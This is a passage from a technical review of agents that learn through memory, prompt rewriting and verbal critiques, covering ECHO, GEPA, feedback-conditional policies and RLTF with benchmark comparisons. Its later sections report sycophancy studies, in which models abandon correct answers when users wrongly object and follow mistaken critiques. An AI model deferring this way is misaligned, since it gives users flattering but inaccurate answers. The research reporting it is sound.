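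## ECHO, Reflexion and GEPA: learning in memory and prompts

A language model's response depends on its weights and on the text it is given. Most of the methods described so far learn by changing the weights. Reflexion, ECHO, BREW and GEPA keep the weights fixed and change the text, either by adding to a memory that the agent reads before each attempt or by rewriting its instructions. If π(y | x, θ, φ) is the probability of response y to task x, given weights θ and extra text φ, then GRPO changes θ and these methods change φ.

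A lesson stored as text can take effect on the next attempt. The approach also works with commercial models whose weights the user can't change, and people can read what the agent has learned. But the agent has to reread the text on every attempt, and a few paragraphs may not be enough to teach it a skill it lacks.

### Reflexion: a note after each failure

Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion in 2023. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a critique of what it did and reads that critique before trying again. Researchers still use Reflexion as a baseline. For example, *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) tests it with a small open model on three sets of simulated tasks.

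The critique helps only if the agent can tell what went wrong. If an agent brought the blue key instead of the red one, writing "I passed the red key in the first room" would help it next time, but writing "I should pay more attention" probably wouldn't.

Agent Workflow Memory (AWM, 2024) avoids vague advice by storing the steps of successful attempts as reusable workflows. But it learns nothing from failures, so an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would store only one workflow.

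### ECHO: a plan for another goal

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) adapted HER to agents that learn through text. HER changes only the goal of an attempt, but the paper's method, ECHO, also lets a language model rewrite the actions. ECHO follows four steps after each attempt.

1. The model summarises the attempt.
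2. It lists goals that it could work out how to reach from what happened. If it lists none, the memory stays the same.
3. It writes a short plan in words for each goal, leaving out detours.
4. If the memory already has a plan for that goal, ECHO keeps the shorter one.

The agent with the blue key could store a direct route to the third room and back. Since it walked past the red key on the way, it could also store a plan for fetching that one. HER couldn't produce that second plan, because the agent never picked up the red key.

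Hu and colleagues compare what three methods stored after the same failed attempt to pick up a grey key.

| Method | What it stored |
|---|---|
| Reflexion | Advice to perform the "pick up" action correctly next to the item and avoid unnecessary turns |
| AWM | An empty workflow, because the attempt failed |
| ECHO | A plan to pick up a grey star: go north from the start, move towards the star in the northeast, pick it up |

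Reflexion's note is about the right goal but contains nothing specific to this environment. ECHO's plan is no help with the key, but it records where to find the star, which the agent may need later.

The agent had only seen the star, so the plan was a guess. The researchers tested 40 such plans by having the agent follow them, and it reached the goal with 34. In four of the six failures the agent departed from the plan, and in the other two the plan included an impossible step.

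The rule of keeping the shorter plan comes from the idea that the best description of something is the shortest sufficient one. However, the rule compares only length, so a plan that leaves out a necessary step could permanently block a longer plan that works. Hu and colleagues report that this was very rare, because the model could decline to propose a goal.

### The grid world and the workplace

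The experiments compared these methods with ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning in words and acting but remembers nothing between attempts. All the agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now well behind the best models.

The first test used a text version of XMiniGrid, a grid world. Each of the 10 environments had four rooms and four objects, and the agent could see only part of its surroundings. It received 16 requests per environment, each to pick up a randomly chosen object within 64 steps. Everything returned to its starting place after each attempt, so a route that worked once would work again.

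ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than ReAct's and 42% higher than the next best method's. Its running average overtook ReAct's after three attempts. Reflexion's notes made no difference to performance. Hu and colleagues also gave AWM the rule of keeping the shorter plan, but this helped only slightly. Most of ECHO's advantage therefore probably came from the plans it wrote after failures.

The second test, PeopleJoinQA, simulates a workplace. The agent answers questions by contacting colleagues and searching documents, but doesn't know at first who has which information. The test had 248 questions across five organisations, and each took about eight messages on average to answer. Reflexion was the most accurate method, and ECHO was 4.6% behind it. ECHO and AWM each saved about 1.6 messages per question, or roughly a fifth. The best method varied from one organisation to another.

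These results suggest that a stored plan is most useful when the same goals recur. With four objects and 16 requests, the agent had to fetch each object about four times. The workplace questions were all different, so a plan for one would rarely answer another, though it could still show the agent whom to ask. General advice such as "check with a second person" may carry over better, which could explain Reflexion's higher accuracy.

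No one seems to have published a replication of this comparison. (*Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* uses the name ECHO for a different method, which trains the weights.) A newer model might find the objects without any memory, so the 80% gain may not carry over to current agents.

### BREW: trying the relabelled task

ECHO stores a plan without testing it. In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, the agent tries the relabelled task first, and about half of the failures become successes.

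A language model is then given each attempt, along with whether it passed or failed, and extracts lessons from it. The lessons from a failure are usually about what to avoid, while those from a success on the relabelled task can be about what to do. BREW combines the lessons into one document per topic, such as searching for files. It then tries several versions of each document and keeps those that help the agent succeed and are easy for it to find when needed.

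The table gives success rates on computer tasks (OSWorld, with two different models), customer service (τ²-Bench) and spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench).

| Benchmark | No memory | BREW without relabelling | BREW with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, o3 | 53.3% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| τ²-Bench | 56.6% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3% | 46.8% | 48.5% |

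Relabelling accounts for 40% to 58% of BREW's total gain. It also requires about 40% more model calls to build the documents, partly because the agent makes extra attempts. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the new tasks from that of the extra attempts.

The paper's figures for relabelling are also slightly inconsistent. The share of successes rises from 50% to about 66%, but it would rise to 75% if half of the failures had become successes.

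BREW learned from only 20 or 30 training tasks per benchmark, so a small amount of experience can be enough. But memory can also make an agent worse. On OSWorld with o3, two other memory systems scored 46.7% and 43.8%, while the agent without memory scored 53.3%. One of them stored attempts almost word for word, and the researchers found that these records misled the agent when a new task differed slightly from the old one.

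### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques to improve an agent's instructions. GEPA stands for Genetic-Pareto. The method is genetic because it derives new prompts from earlier ones and keeps only those that do better. The designer provides a starting prompt, some training tasks, and a function that returns both a score and written feedback for each attempt. Some of the training tasks serve as a validation set for comparing prompts.

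1. GEPA picks one of the prompts it has kept so far.
2. The agent attempts three training tasks with that prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and the feedback, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The agent attempts the same three tasks with the revised prompt. If the average score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the revision.
5. If it does improve, GEPA tests the revised prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the collection.

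When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. If an agent has several modules with separate prompts, GEPA revises one at a time.

One of the tasks, HotpotQA, contains questions that require information from more than one document. The starting prompt for the second search only instructed the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's final prompt included an instruction to search for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

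Step 1 uses a Pareto set, which keeps any prompt that is best on at least one task, even if its average score is low. Suppose GEPA has three prompts for the key-fetching agent and four validation tasks.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Check the floor of each room" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B: "Put down what you hold before picking up a key" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
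| C: "Walk slowly" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. It keeps B, despite its low average, because only B solves task 4. A is best on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A with 75% probability and B with 25%. A later revision of B might keep its advice about putting things down and add an instruction to check the floor.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the Pareto rule on four tasks with the open model Qwen3-8B. It raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always revised the prompt with the best average. Under that simpler rule, GEPA tends to get stuck making small changes to one prompt that did well early.

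### GEPA against GRPO

The main comparison with GRPO also used Qwen3-8B. GRPO made 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA made between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
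| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average score is about 6 points higher. An earlier abstract of *GEPA* reported a 10% lead across four tasks. The current version adds the two mathematics tasks, where GEPA has little or no advantage.

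HotpotQA and HoVer account for almost all of the 6 points. On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead is only 0.7 points. In HotpotQA and HoVer, the written feedback named the relevant documents that the agent had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. GEPA's lead may therefore come as much from this extra information as from how it learns. Critiques are meant to use such information, but it is not available for every task.

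The paper also reports that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO. This figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. GRPO ran for 24,000 attempts on that task and finished slightly below the starting score, so the figure doesn't show how many attempts GRPO needs to match GEPA. Over their full budgets, GRPO used about 6 times as many attempts as GEPA on average.

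GEPA used most of its attempts to test prompts on the validation set. It used only 79 to 737 attempts at training tasks to reach its best prompts, so a smaller validation set might reduce the total further. These counts exclude calls to the model that writes the revisions.

### What happens when GRPO-style training runs for longer

Reinforcement learning (RL) on LLMs often uses far more than 24,000 attempts. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), including Agrawal, the first author of the GEPA paper, ran RL for longer. They trained Qwen3-8B with a close relative of GRPO on two tasks, predicting the output of code (CodeIO) and a hard version of HoVer. On CodeIO, RL had used about 280,000 attempts by the point of comparison.

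| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA alone | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| RL alone | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA once, then RL | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Alternating GEPA and RL | 43.7% | 22.9% |

With enough attempts, changing the weights achieved more than changing the prompt. A good starting prompt made no lasting difference, probably because the model eventually learned the same things from the rewards. The tasks and the training algorithm differ from those in the original comparison, so this is not a strict replication.

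The best method alternates between GEPA and RL. It runs GEPA every six training steps, keeps up to eight prompts and spreads each group of attempts across them. It reached RL's best accuracy on both tasks with 51% fewer attempts, including those GEPA made.

A separate experiment shows how critiques can help when rewards are sparse. The model had to find a path between two points in a network and almost never succeeded at first. With RL alone, rewards stayed near zero for about 250 steps, but the alternating method began earning rewards after about 50. The feedback identified where each path went wrong, and GEPA used it to write prompts that solved a few of the problems. Some groups of attempts then contained both successes and failures, which RL could learn from.

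Tiwari and colleagues also tried LANPO, in which the model reads reflections on its own earlier attempts during training, much as in Reflexion. It reached 18.0% on HoVer-hard, slightly below RL alone. Reflections may therefore add little to RL when they aren't tested against the reward.

### When a better prompt exists

GEPA can help only if some change to the prompt would improve performance. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tests this by planting a harmful rounding rule in an agent's instructions. GEPA removed the rule and raised accuracy by 14.4 points. When GEPA ran without the planted rule, accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

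Two simpler methods, which rewrote all or part of the instructions after each failure, gained 14.5 and 13.3 points on the agent with the planted rule, so a Pareto set was apparently unnecessary for finding a single obvious fault. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that Chang and Chen got competitive results from a simpler search called Naive Prompt Optimization, though GRPO did better on some of their tasks.

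GEPA sometimes fails to improve on the original prompt. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to look for a prompt that would make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions about as often as people do. After about 8,000 evaluations, it had not found one better than the original.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) tested GEPA on two newer models. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, GEPA raised accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from formatting answers as the scoring program expected. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, where GEPA had its largest lead over GRPO in the original paper. But in this test the models received all the relevant documents in advance, so there were no search queries to improve.

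They also estimate how far a prompt can appear to improve by luck. If GEPA tests k equally good prompts on n validation tasks and picks the best, the expected gain is roughly

(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in score between a new prompt and the original across tasks. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, σ was 18.1 points, n was 100 and k was 9, so luck alone could produce a gain of about 3.8 points. GEPA's chosen prompt gained 1.3 points in validation and then scored 0.8 points below the original on the test questions. On MATH-500, the validation gain was 6.0 points against an estimate of 3.4 for luck, and the improvement carried over to the test. The formula is only a rough guide because GEPA's prompts descend from one another and are not independent tries.

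### Lessons that carry over and lessons that don't

Text is easier to move between models than weights are. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on the six tasks rose from 53.0 to 62.0 when Agrawal and colleagues gave it the prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B. Prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised the score to 65.2.

Learned prompts can transfer poorly to new tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimised an agent's prompt on one set of command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and then on another. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly with lessons about individual tasks, and the lessons from the first set made the agent worse at later tasks.

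GEPA's published instructions for writing revisions may encourage this. They tell the model to include any general strategy it finds and all the niche facts about the task, which may not hold for the next task.

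## Feedback-conditional policies: treating the critique as the goal

Feedback-conditional policies apply hindsight relabelling to language feedback by treating each critique as the goal of the attempt that earned it. An answer that a reviewer calls "correct but long-winded" is a successful response to a request for a correct but long-winded answer. The model learns to produce each answer when given its critique. At test time, the user asks for an answer that would earn praise.

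### Wrong answers on request

*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses only two goals. Its method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), starts with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and repeats two steps.

1. The model answers a batch of training questions, with enough randomness to produce varied answers.
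2. A program checks each answer against the known solution. If the answer is wrong, the program changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then trains on all the pairs of instructions and answers.

The training loss has three terms:

loss = supervised + α · contrastive + β · entropy,

with α = 1 and β = 0.001. The supervised term makes each answer more likely under its new instruction, and the entropy term keeps the answers varied. The contrastive term stops the model from ignoring the instruction. For answers oᵢ, questions qᵢ and instructions pᵢ in a batch, it is

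−Σᵢ log [P(oᵢ | qᵢ, pᵢ) / Σₖ P(oᵢ | qₖ, pₖ)].

Suppose a batch contains one question under both instructions, and the wrong answer "B" has a probability of 0.3 under each. The fraction for that answer is 0.5, which adds 0.69 to the loss. If the probability rises to 0.4 under "wrong" and falls to 0.1 under "correct", the fraction becomes 0.8 and adds 0.22.

Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, using FLAN-T5-large, a small model from 2022. HIR's average accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 34.7% for PPO and 56.2% for a method that imitated only the correct answers. The scores are dated, but the comparison with imitation is still useful because both methods used the same code and settings. More than half of HIR's lead over imitation came from two of the tasks, both multiple-choice puzzles about people swapping balls.

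### From ratings to words

In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) put a worse and a better answer in the same training text, labelled "Bad" and "Good". At test time, the prompt ends with "Good". Human judges preferred the resulting summaries in 45% of comparisons and those of a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback in 31%, with the rest ties. The labels came from ratings and fixed templates, so they contained no more information than the ratings.

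Even so, words can work better than arbitrary codes. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala et al., 2024) converted a reward model's scores into five labels from "Horrible" to "Excellent". With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model's summaries beat PPO's half the time, although PPO had used about six times as many training prompts. An earlier method that used five meaningless tokens instead won only 36% of its comparisons with PPO. The words presumably helped because the model had already learned what they mean. But training on longer, free-form critiques written by GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a model no better than the starting one.

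### Three answers and three critiques

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, had more success with varied critiques. They call their model a feedback-conditional policy (FCP). For a question x, an answer o and a critique c, its first training stage aims for

P(o | x, c) = π_ref(o | x) · p(c | x, o) / P(c | x),

where π_ref is the model before training and p(c | x, o) is the probability that the feedback provider gives this critique to this answer. P(c | x) is how often the critique occurs overall. This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in goal-conditioned imitation, with the critique in place of the goal.

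Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a mathematics question. The last three columns show how often the provider gives each critique.

| Answer | Share of attempts | "Correct and concise" | "Correct but long-winded" | "Concise but wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 10% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Long and correct | 30% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Short and wrong | 60% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

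The short correct answer receives the feedback "correct and concise" in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of all attempts, and the long one does in 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. When asked for a correct and concise answer, a model that has learned the formula exactly will therefore give the short one 8/11, or about 73%, of the time.

A single score would discard some of this information. Suppose the provider gives the short correct answer 9 out of 10, the long correct answer 6 because of its length, and the wrong answer 6 because of an arithmetic slip. In a group with one of each, GRPO's advantages would be 2, −1 and −1, so training would discourage the long correct answer as much as the wrong one. Scoring only correctness would separate the long answer from the wrong one but ignore length. The critiques keep both facts, so the model can learn about correctness from the long answer and about brevity from the wrong one.

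To learn the formula, the model trains on stored questions x, answers o and critiques c to maximise the average of log π(o | x, c). Luo and colleagues prove that the ideal policy for a given kind of praise also maximises a reward, log p(praise | x, o), minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The theory therefore still contains a numerical reward, although nobody has to calculate it.

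The second stage, online bootstrapping, collects new answers in a loop.

1. Draw a piece of praise from a pool, and have the model write an answer meant to earn it.
2. Get a fresh critique of that answer.
3. Train the model to produce the answer given the fresh critique, whatever the original request was.

If the model is conditioned on "correct and concise" but the feedback provider calls its answer "concise but wrong", the answer becomes a training example for "concise but wrong". In the table's example, one round of this relabelling raises the share of short correct answers from 73% to 96%.

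### Comparison with scalar rewards

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on mathematics problems and separately on general reasoning questions. A small commercial model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the critiques and gave the scores from 0 to 10 that the GRPO baseline used as rewards. The other baseline, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), trains only on correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

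| Method | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| RFT | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| FCP, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| RFT, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| FCP with bootstrapping | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Without new attempts, FCP trails RFT. With bootstrapping, it matches the best scalar-reward method in each column, and its leads of 0.3 points are too small to matter. Changing the batch settings alone moved FCP's mathematics score from 35.3% to 38.7%. Results also vary by benchmark. FCP solved 7.5% of the problems on the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 13.3% for GRPO, but it led on the 2024 AIME, with 25.0% to GRPO's 20.0%.

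FCP shows no clear gain in sample efficiency either. FCP and GRPO both reached their best accuracy within 30 training steps, or about 246,000 answers for FCP.

The critiques may have been too vague to help more. GPT-5-nano had to describe each answer using only adjectives and adverbs, without mentioning where it went wrong. Such a critique is more like a set of ratings than a specific comment such as "you passed the red key in the first room". Training on casual comments like those of ordinary users lowered the score by another 2.5 points, though the model still scored 5.8 points above the untrained one.

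The paper's title also overstates how far the method avoids scores and checking. GPT-5-nano saw the reference answer to each problem, and the researchers used its scores to choose the pool of praise. They also dropped questions from the first stage if the model's eight answers were all correct or all wrong. GRPO's reward was GPT-5-nano's overall rating, whereas mathematics training often checks the final answer directly. The comparison therefore shows that verbal feedback can replace that rating, but it doesn't test whether it can replace a reliable checker.

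### If there are no good attempts to imitate

The formula multiplies by π_ref, so an answer the original model never gives has probability 0, however much praise it would earn. Liu and colleagues describe a similar limit for standard return-conditioned imitation, which does no better than the best attempt in its data.

Luo and colleagues reply that a language model can combine what it learns from different critiques. They compare this to an image generator that has seen pictures of bananas and of surfers, and can then draw a surfing banana. A model might learn to be correct from answers that are right but long-winded, and to be concise from answers that are short but wrong, then do both at once. This is plausible, but it depends on how well the network generalises, and the formula does not guarantee it. Their experiments are a weak test of the claim, because every question in the first stage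 had at least one correct answer.

HIR's results suggest that the value of learning from failures depends on the task. In a puzzle where seven people swap balls, the untrained model was right 6.6% of the time. HIR raised this to 42.6%, while imitating correct answers raised it to 10.0%. On sorting words alphabetically, where the untrained model scored 1.1%, both methods reached 3.4%, while training on the correct solutions reached 24.7%. The tasks probably differ because ruling out one of seven options narrows the choice considerably, while ruling out one badly sorted list barely helps.

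If the data do contain successes, imitating them is a cautious way to improve a policy, according to a theoretical result in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026). The result assumes that "success" means the same thing in training and evaluation. Under that assumption, the method's weakness is that it changes the policy too little when the agent's actions have little influence on success.

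Praise for brevity violates that condition if the evaluation measures only accuracy. When Luo and colleagues included such praise in bootstrapping, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so they had to remove it. Their final method would therefore exclude the request for a "correct and concise" answer in the example above.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that feedback-conditional methods are also limited because they use critiques to relabel failed attempts, but not to identify which parts were wrong. Song and colleagues instead have the model use the critique to write a better answer, which then becomes training data.

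### Obeying a mistaken critique

FCP learns to produce what the critique describes. After the first stage, Luo and colleagues' model solved 68.5% of the MATH-500 problems when they asked for an answer that would earn praise, and 17.1% when they asked for one that a reviewer would call incoherent and incomplete. A standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 76% and 78% regardless of the critique they specified.

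In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained in this way may follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong. Wrong critiques can also do harm during training. Suppose the provider in the earlier example mistakenly calls 5% of the short wrong answers "correct and concise". Short wrong answers are so common that they then make up 21% of the examples with that praise. A round of bootstrapping reduces this to 2%, because the provider catches most of the wrong answers. But if it praises the short wrong answer as often as the short correct one, further rounds cannot separate them, and the wrong answer stays six times as common. Luo and colleagues' provider could check the reference answer, which should have made such errors rare.

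Users can also give mistaken critiques after deployment. Many models accept such critiques even without feedback-conditional training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that when users questioned its answers, the chatbot Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model told that its answer was wrong abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. Some answers would have changed anyway, but accuracy was still 3 to 9 points lower than after a neutral request to review the answer.

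In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when a user objects was largely absent before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and present in every version after it. This suggests that training can teach models to defer, but it doesn't show whether conditioning on critiques makes them more deferential.

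The wording of a critique may matter more than the fact that it is negative. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that two GPT models kept all their correct answers after a critique of their reasoning, unless the critique also told them that they had been wrong. The samples were small (20 correct answers per model in the main comparison). *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that even a challenge with no useful information can help a model correct itself if it has room to reason before replying. *Feedback Friction* (2025), however, describes models that resist external feedback despite several chances to correct their answers, and finds that high confidence in the first answer doesn't explain this resistance.

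All these tests challenge an answer the model has already given, but FCP places the desired critique before the question, between special markers. A developer could always put praise there and treat users' objections as ordinary conversation. This would stop users from directly requesting a bad answer, but the model might still give in when a user wrongly objects to a good one.

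## RLTF and SDPO: training until the critique is no longer needed

A language model often writes a better answer after reading a critique of its first one. But users want the better answer straight away, and few will write a critique to get it. Two methods from early 2026, Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback (RLTF) and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), use critiques only during training. The main version of RLTF has the model revise its answer after a critique, then trains it to give the revised answer without seeing the critique. SDPO uses the feedback to rescore each token of the model's original answer, without asking for a revision.

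### Fine-tuning on revised answers

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO until its accuracy stopped rising. The model still failed about 29% of its training questions on all four tries. Given step-by-step critiques, it correctly revised its answers to 55% of those questions, compared with 7% when it was told only that it was wrong. Adding the correct final answer to that message didn't help further. Many of these questions were therefore within the model's reach, although GRPO alone had not taught it to solve them.

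The simplest way to use a revision is to fine-tune on it. In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues trained a model to give its revised answer to the original question without the critique. Later comparisons found only modest benefits. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct revisions raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 32.0% to 35.2%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. On a set of coding problems, Hübotter and colleagues found that a similar method beat GRPO by 1.5 points but scored 6.1 points below SDPO and generated twice as many answers.

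With this kind of fine-tuning, the model learns nothing from failed revisions. It also learns to copy text that it would be unlikely to write without the critique, which can make training unstable.

### Critique-GRPO: adding revisions to the group

Critique-GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues first released in 2025, uses revisions within GRPO. If every first attempt at a question fails, the model revises each one after a critique. The method then adds a few of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones where possible. Suppose eight attempts fail and the method adds one correct revision. The mean reward is 1/9, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.89 and each failure gets −0.11. Without the revision, every attempt would have an advantage of 0.

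Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.1% accuracy on the eight benchmarks, compared with 41.2% when trained with GRPO. The stronger Qwen3-8B averaged 68.3%, compared with 63.8% with GRPO.

Little of this gain comes directly from the content of the critiques. When the researchers added their changes to GRPO one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B, removing a penalty for moving away from the original model gained 1.5 points. Adding a revision chosen at random gained 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions gained 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from a change to the training formula that gives more weight to revision tokens the model had given a low probability. This change requires revisions. A version whose critiques stated only that the answer was wrong still reached 44.6%, which closes more than half of the gap between GRPO and the full method.

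### RLTF: learning from the second answer

For each question x, the model in RLTF writes a first answer y₀, receives a critique c and writes a revised answer y₁. If ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the combined reward of the two answers, the model can raise that total by getting better at following critiques, without improving its first answers. Song and colleagues found that training on both answers usually improved the first one no more than GRPO without critiques did.

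Their first remedy, self-distillation, adds an update aimed at the first answer.

1. The model writes a group of first answers, and a program or another model scores them.
2. The feedback provider writes a critique of each, and the model writes a revised answer.
3. Each revised answer gets the advantage Aᵢ = r₁ᵢ − r̄₀, where r₁ᵢ is its own reward and r̄₀ is the mean reward of the first answers.
4. Training makes revised answers with a positive advantage more likely as responses to the original question alone, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

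The usual GRPO baseline would be the mean reward of the revised answers, but good critiques would then make most groups silent. If 95% of revised answers are correct, the chance that a group of eight is silent is

0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸ ≈ 0.66,

so about 66% of groups would give no update. If 99% are correct, the figure is 92%. The better the revised answers became, the less the model would learn from them.

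Using the mean reward of the first answers as the baseline avoids this problem. If one first answer in eight is correct, r̄₀ is 0.125 and every correct revision has an advantage of 0.875. The updates shrink only as the first answers improve.

Subtracting a baseline is normally harmless because it doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so

Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = 0,

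where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's weights. Song and colleagues prove that this holds for r̄₀ if they correct for the fact that the revised answers came from a model that had seen the critique. The correction multiplies each update by

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, y₀, c),

which is a product of one ratio per token. As in LfH, the robot method that relabels failures, such products become extreme over long sequences. Training with the correction was unstable even when the researchers limited the ratios, so they left it out.

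Without the correction, the baseline changes the average update. If every revision is correct, the method imitates them with a strength of 1 − r̄₀. This is close to what Scheurer and colleagues did, except that questions the model already answers well count for less. Failed revisions also contribute to the update, provided at least one first answer was correct. In experiments on logic puzzles and mathematics, the new baseline did better than both the usual one and imitation of correct revisions.

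### RLTF: predicting the critique

The second remedy, feedback modelling, trains the model to write the critique itself. Given a question and its own answer, the model learns to predict the feedback provider's words by minimising

loss = −log π(c | x, y).

Training adds this loss, with a chosen weight, to ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers. The model doesn't copy any revisions.

It may not be obvious why learning to criticise would improve the answers. Song and colleagues start from how little an agent learns from rewards when it rarely succeeds. Let e be the share of attempts that succeed. Failures have a reward of 0 and add nothing to the basic estimate of how to change a weight. If the successes contribute m on average, with a mean square of s, then over all attempts the average is em and the mean square is es. The ratio of signal to noise is

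em / √(es) = √e · m/√s ≤ √e,

because m² is never larger than s. Averaging n attempts improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so the agent needs about 1/e attempts before the signal stands out. For the key task, where e = 0.001, that means about 1,000 attempts for one reliable estimate. All 1,000 could come with a critique to learn from.

They also argue that successes may all push the model's internal features in a few similar directions, whereas critiques can change features that the reward barely affects. The proof uses a simplified model and a fixed set of attempts, and assumes that the critiques contain information about these features. It shows that the features will change, but not that the change will improve the answers.

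### How well RLTF worked

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table shows the quality of the learner's first answer after training, with no critique available. Writing scores are out of 10, and the names in brackets are the mathematics training sets.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO on both answers | Feedback Descent | RLTF, self-distillation | RLTF, feedback modelling |
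|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 5.5% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 3.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 41.5% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 42.4% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
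| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 5.30 | 6.71 | 6.39 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.25 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Both versions of RLTF beat every baseline on every task, but by widely varying margins. On Knights and Knaves, where the model must work out who is lying, accuracy was more than double GRPO's. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the largest gain over GRPO was 3.0 percentage points, or less than one problem.

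Binary Matrix is an exception to the claim that training on both answers does little to improve the first. GRPO reached 12.5% when trained on first answers alone and 95.0% when trained on both, so on this task the benefit of the critiques carried over to first answers without a special method.

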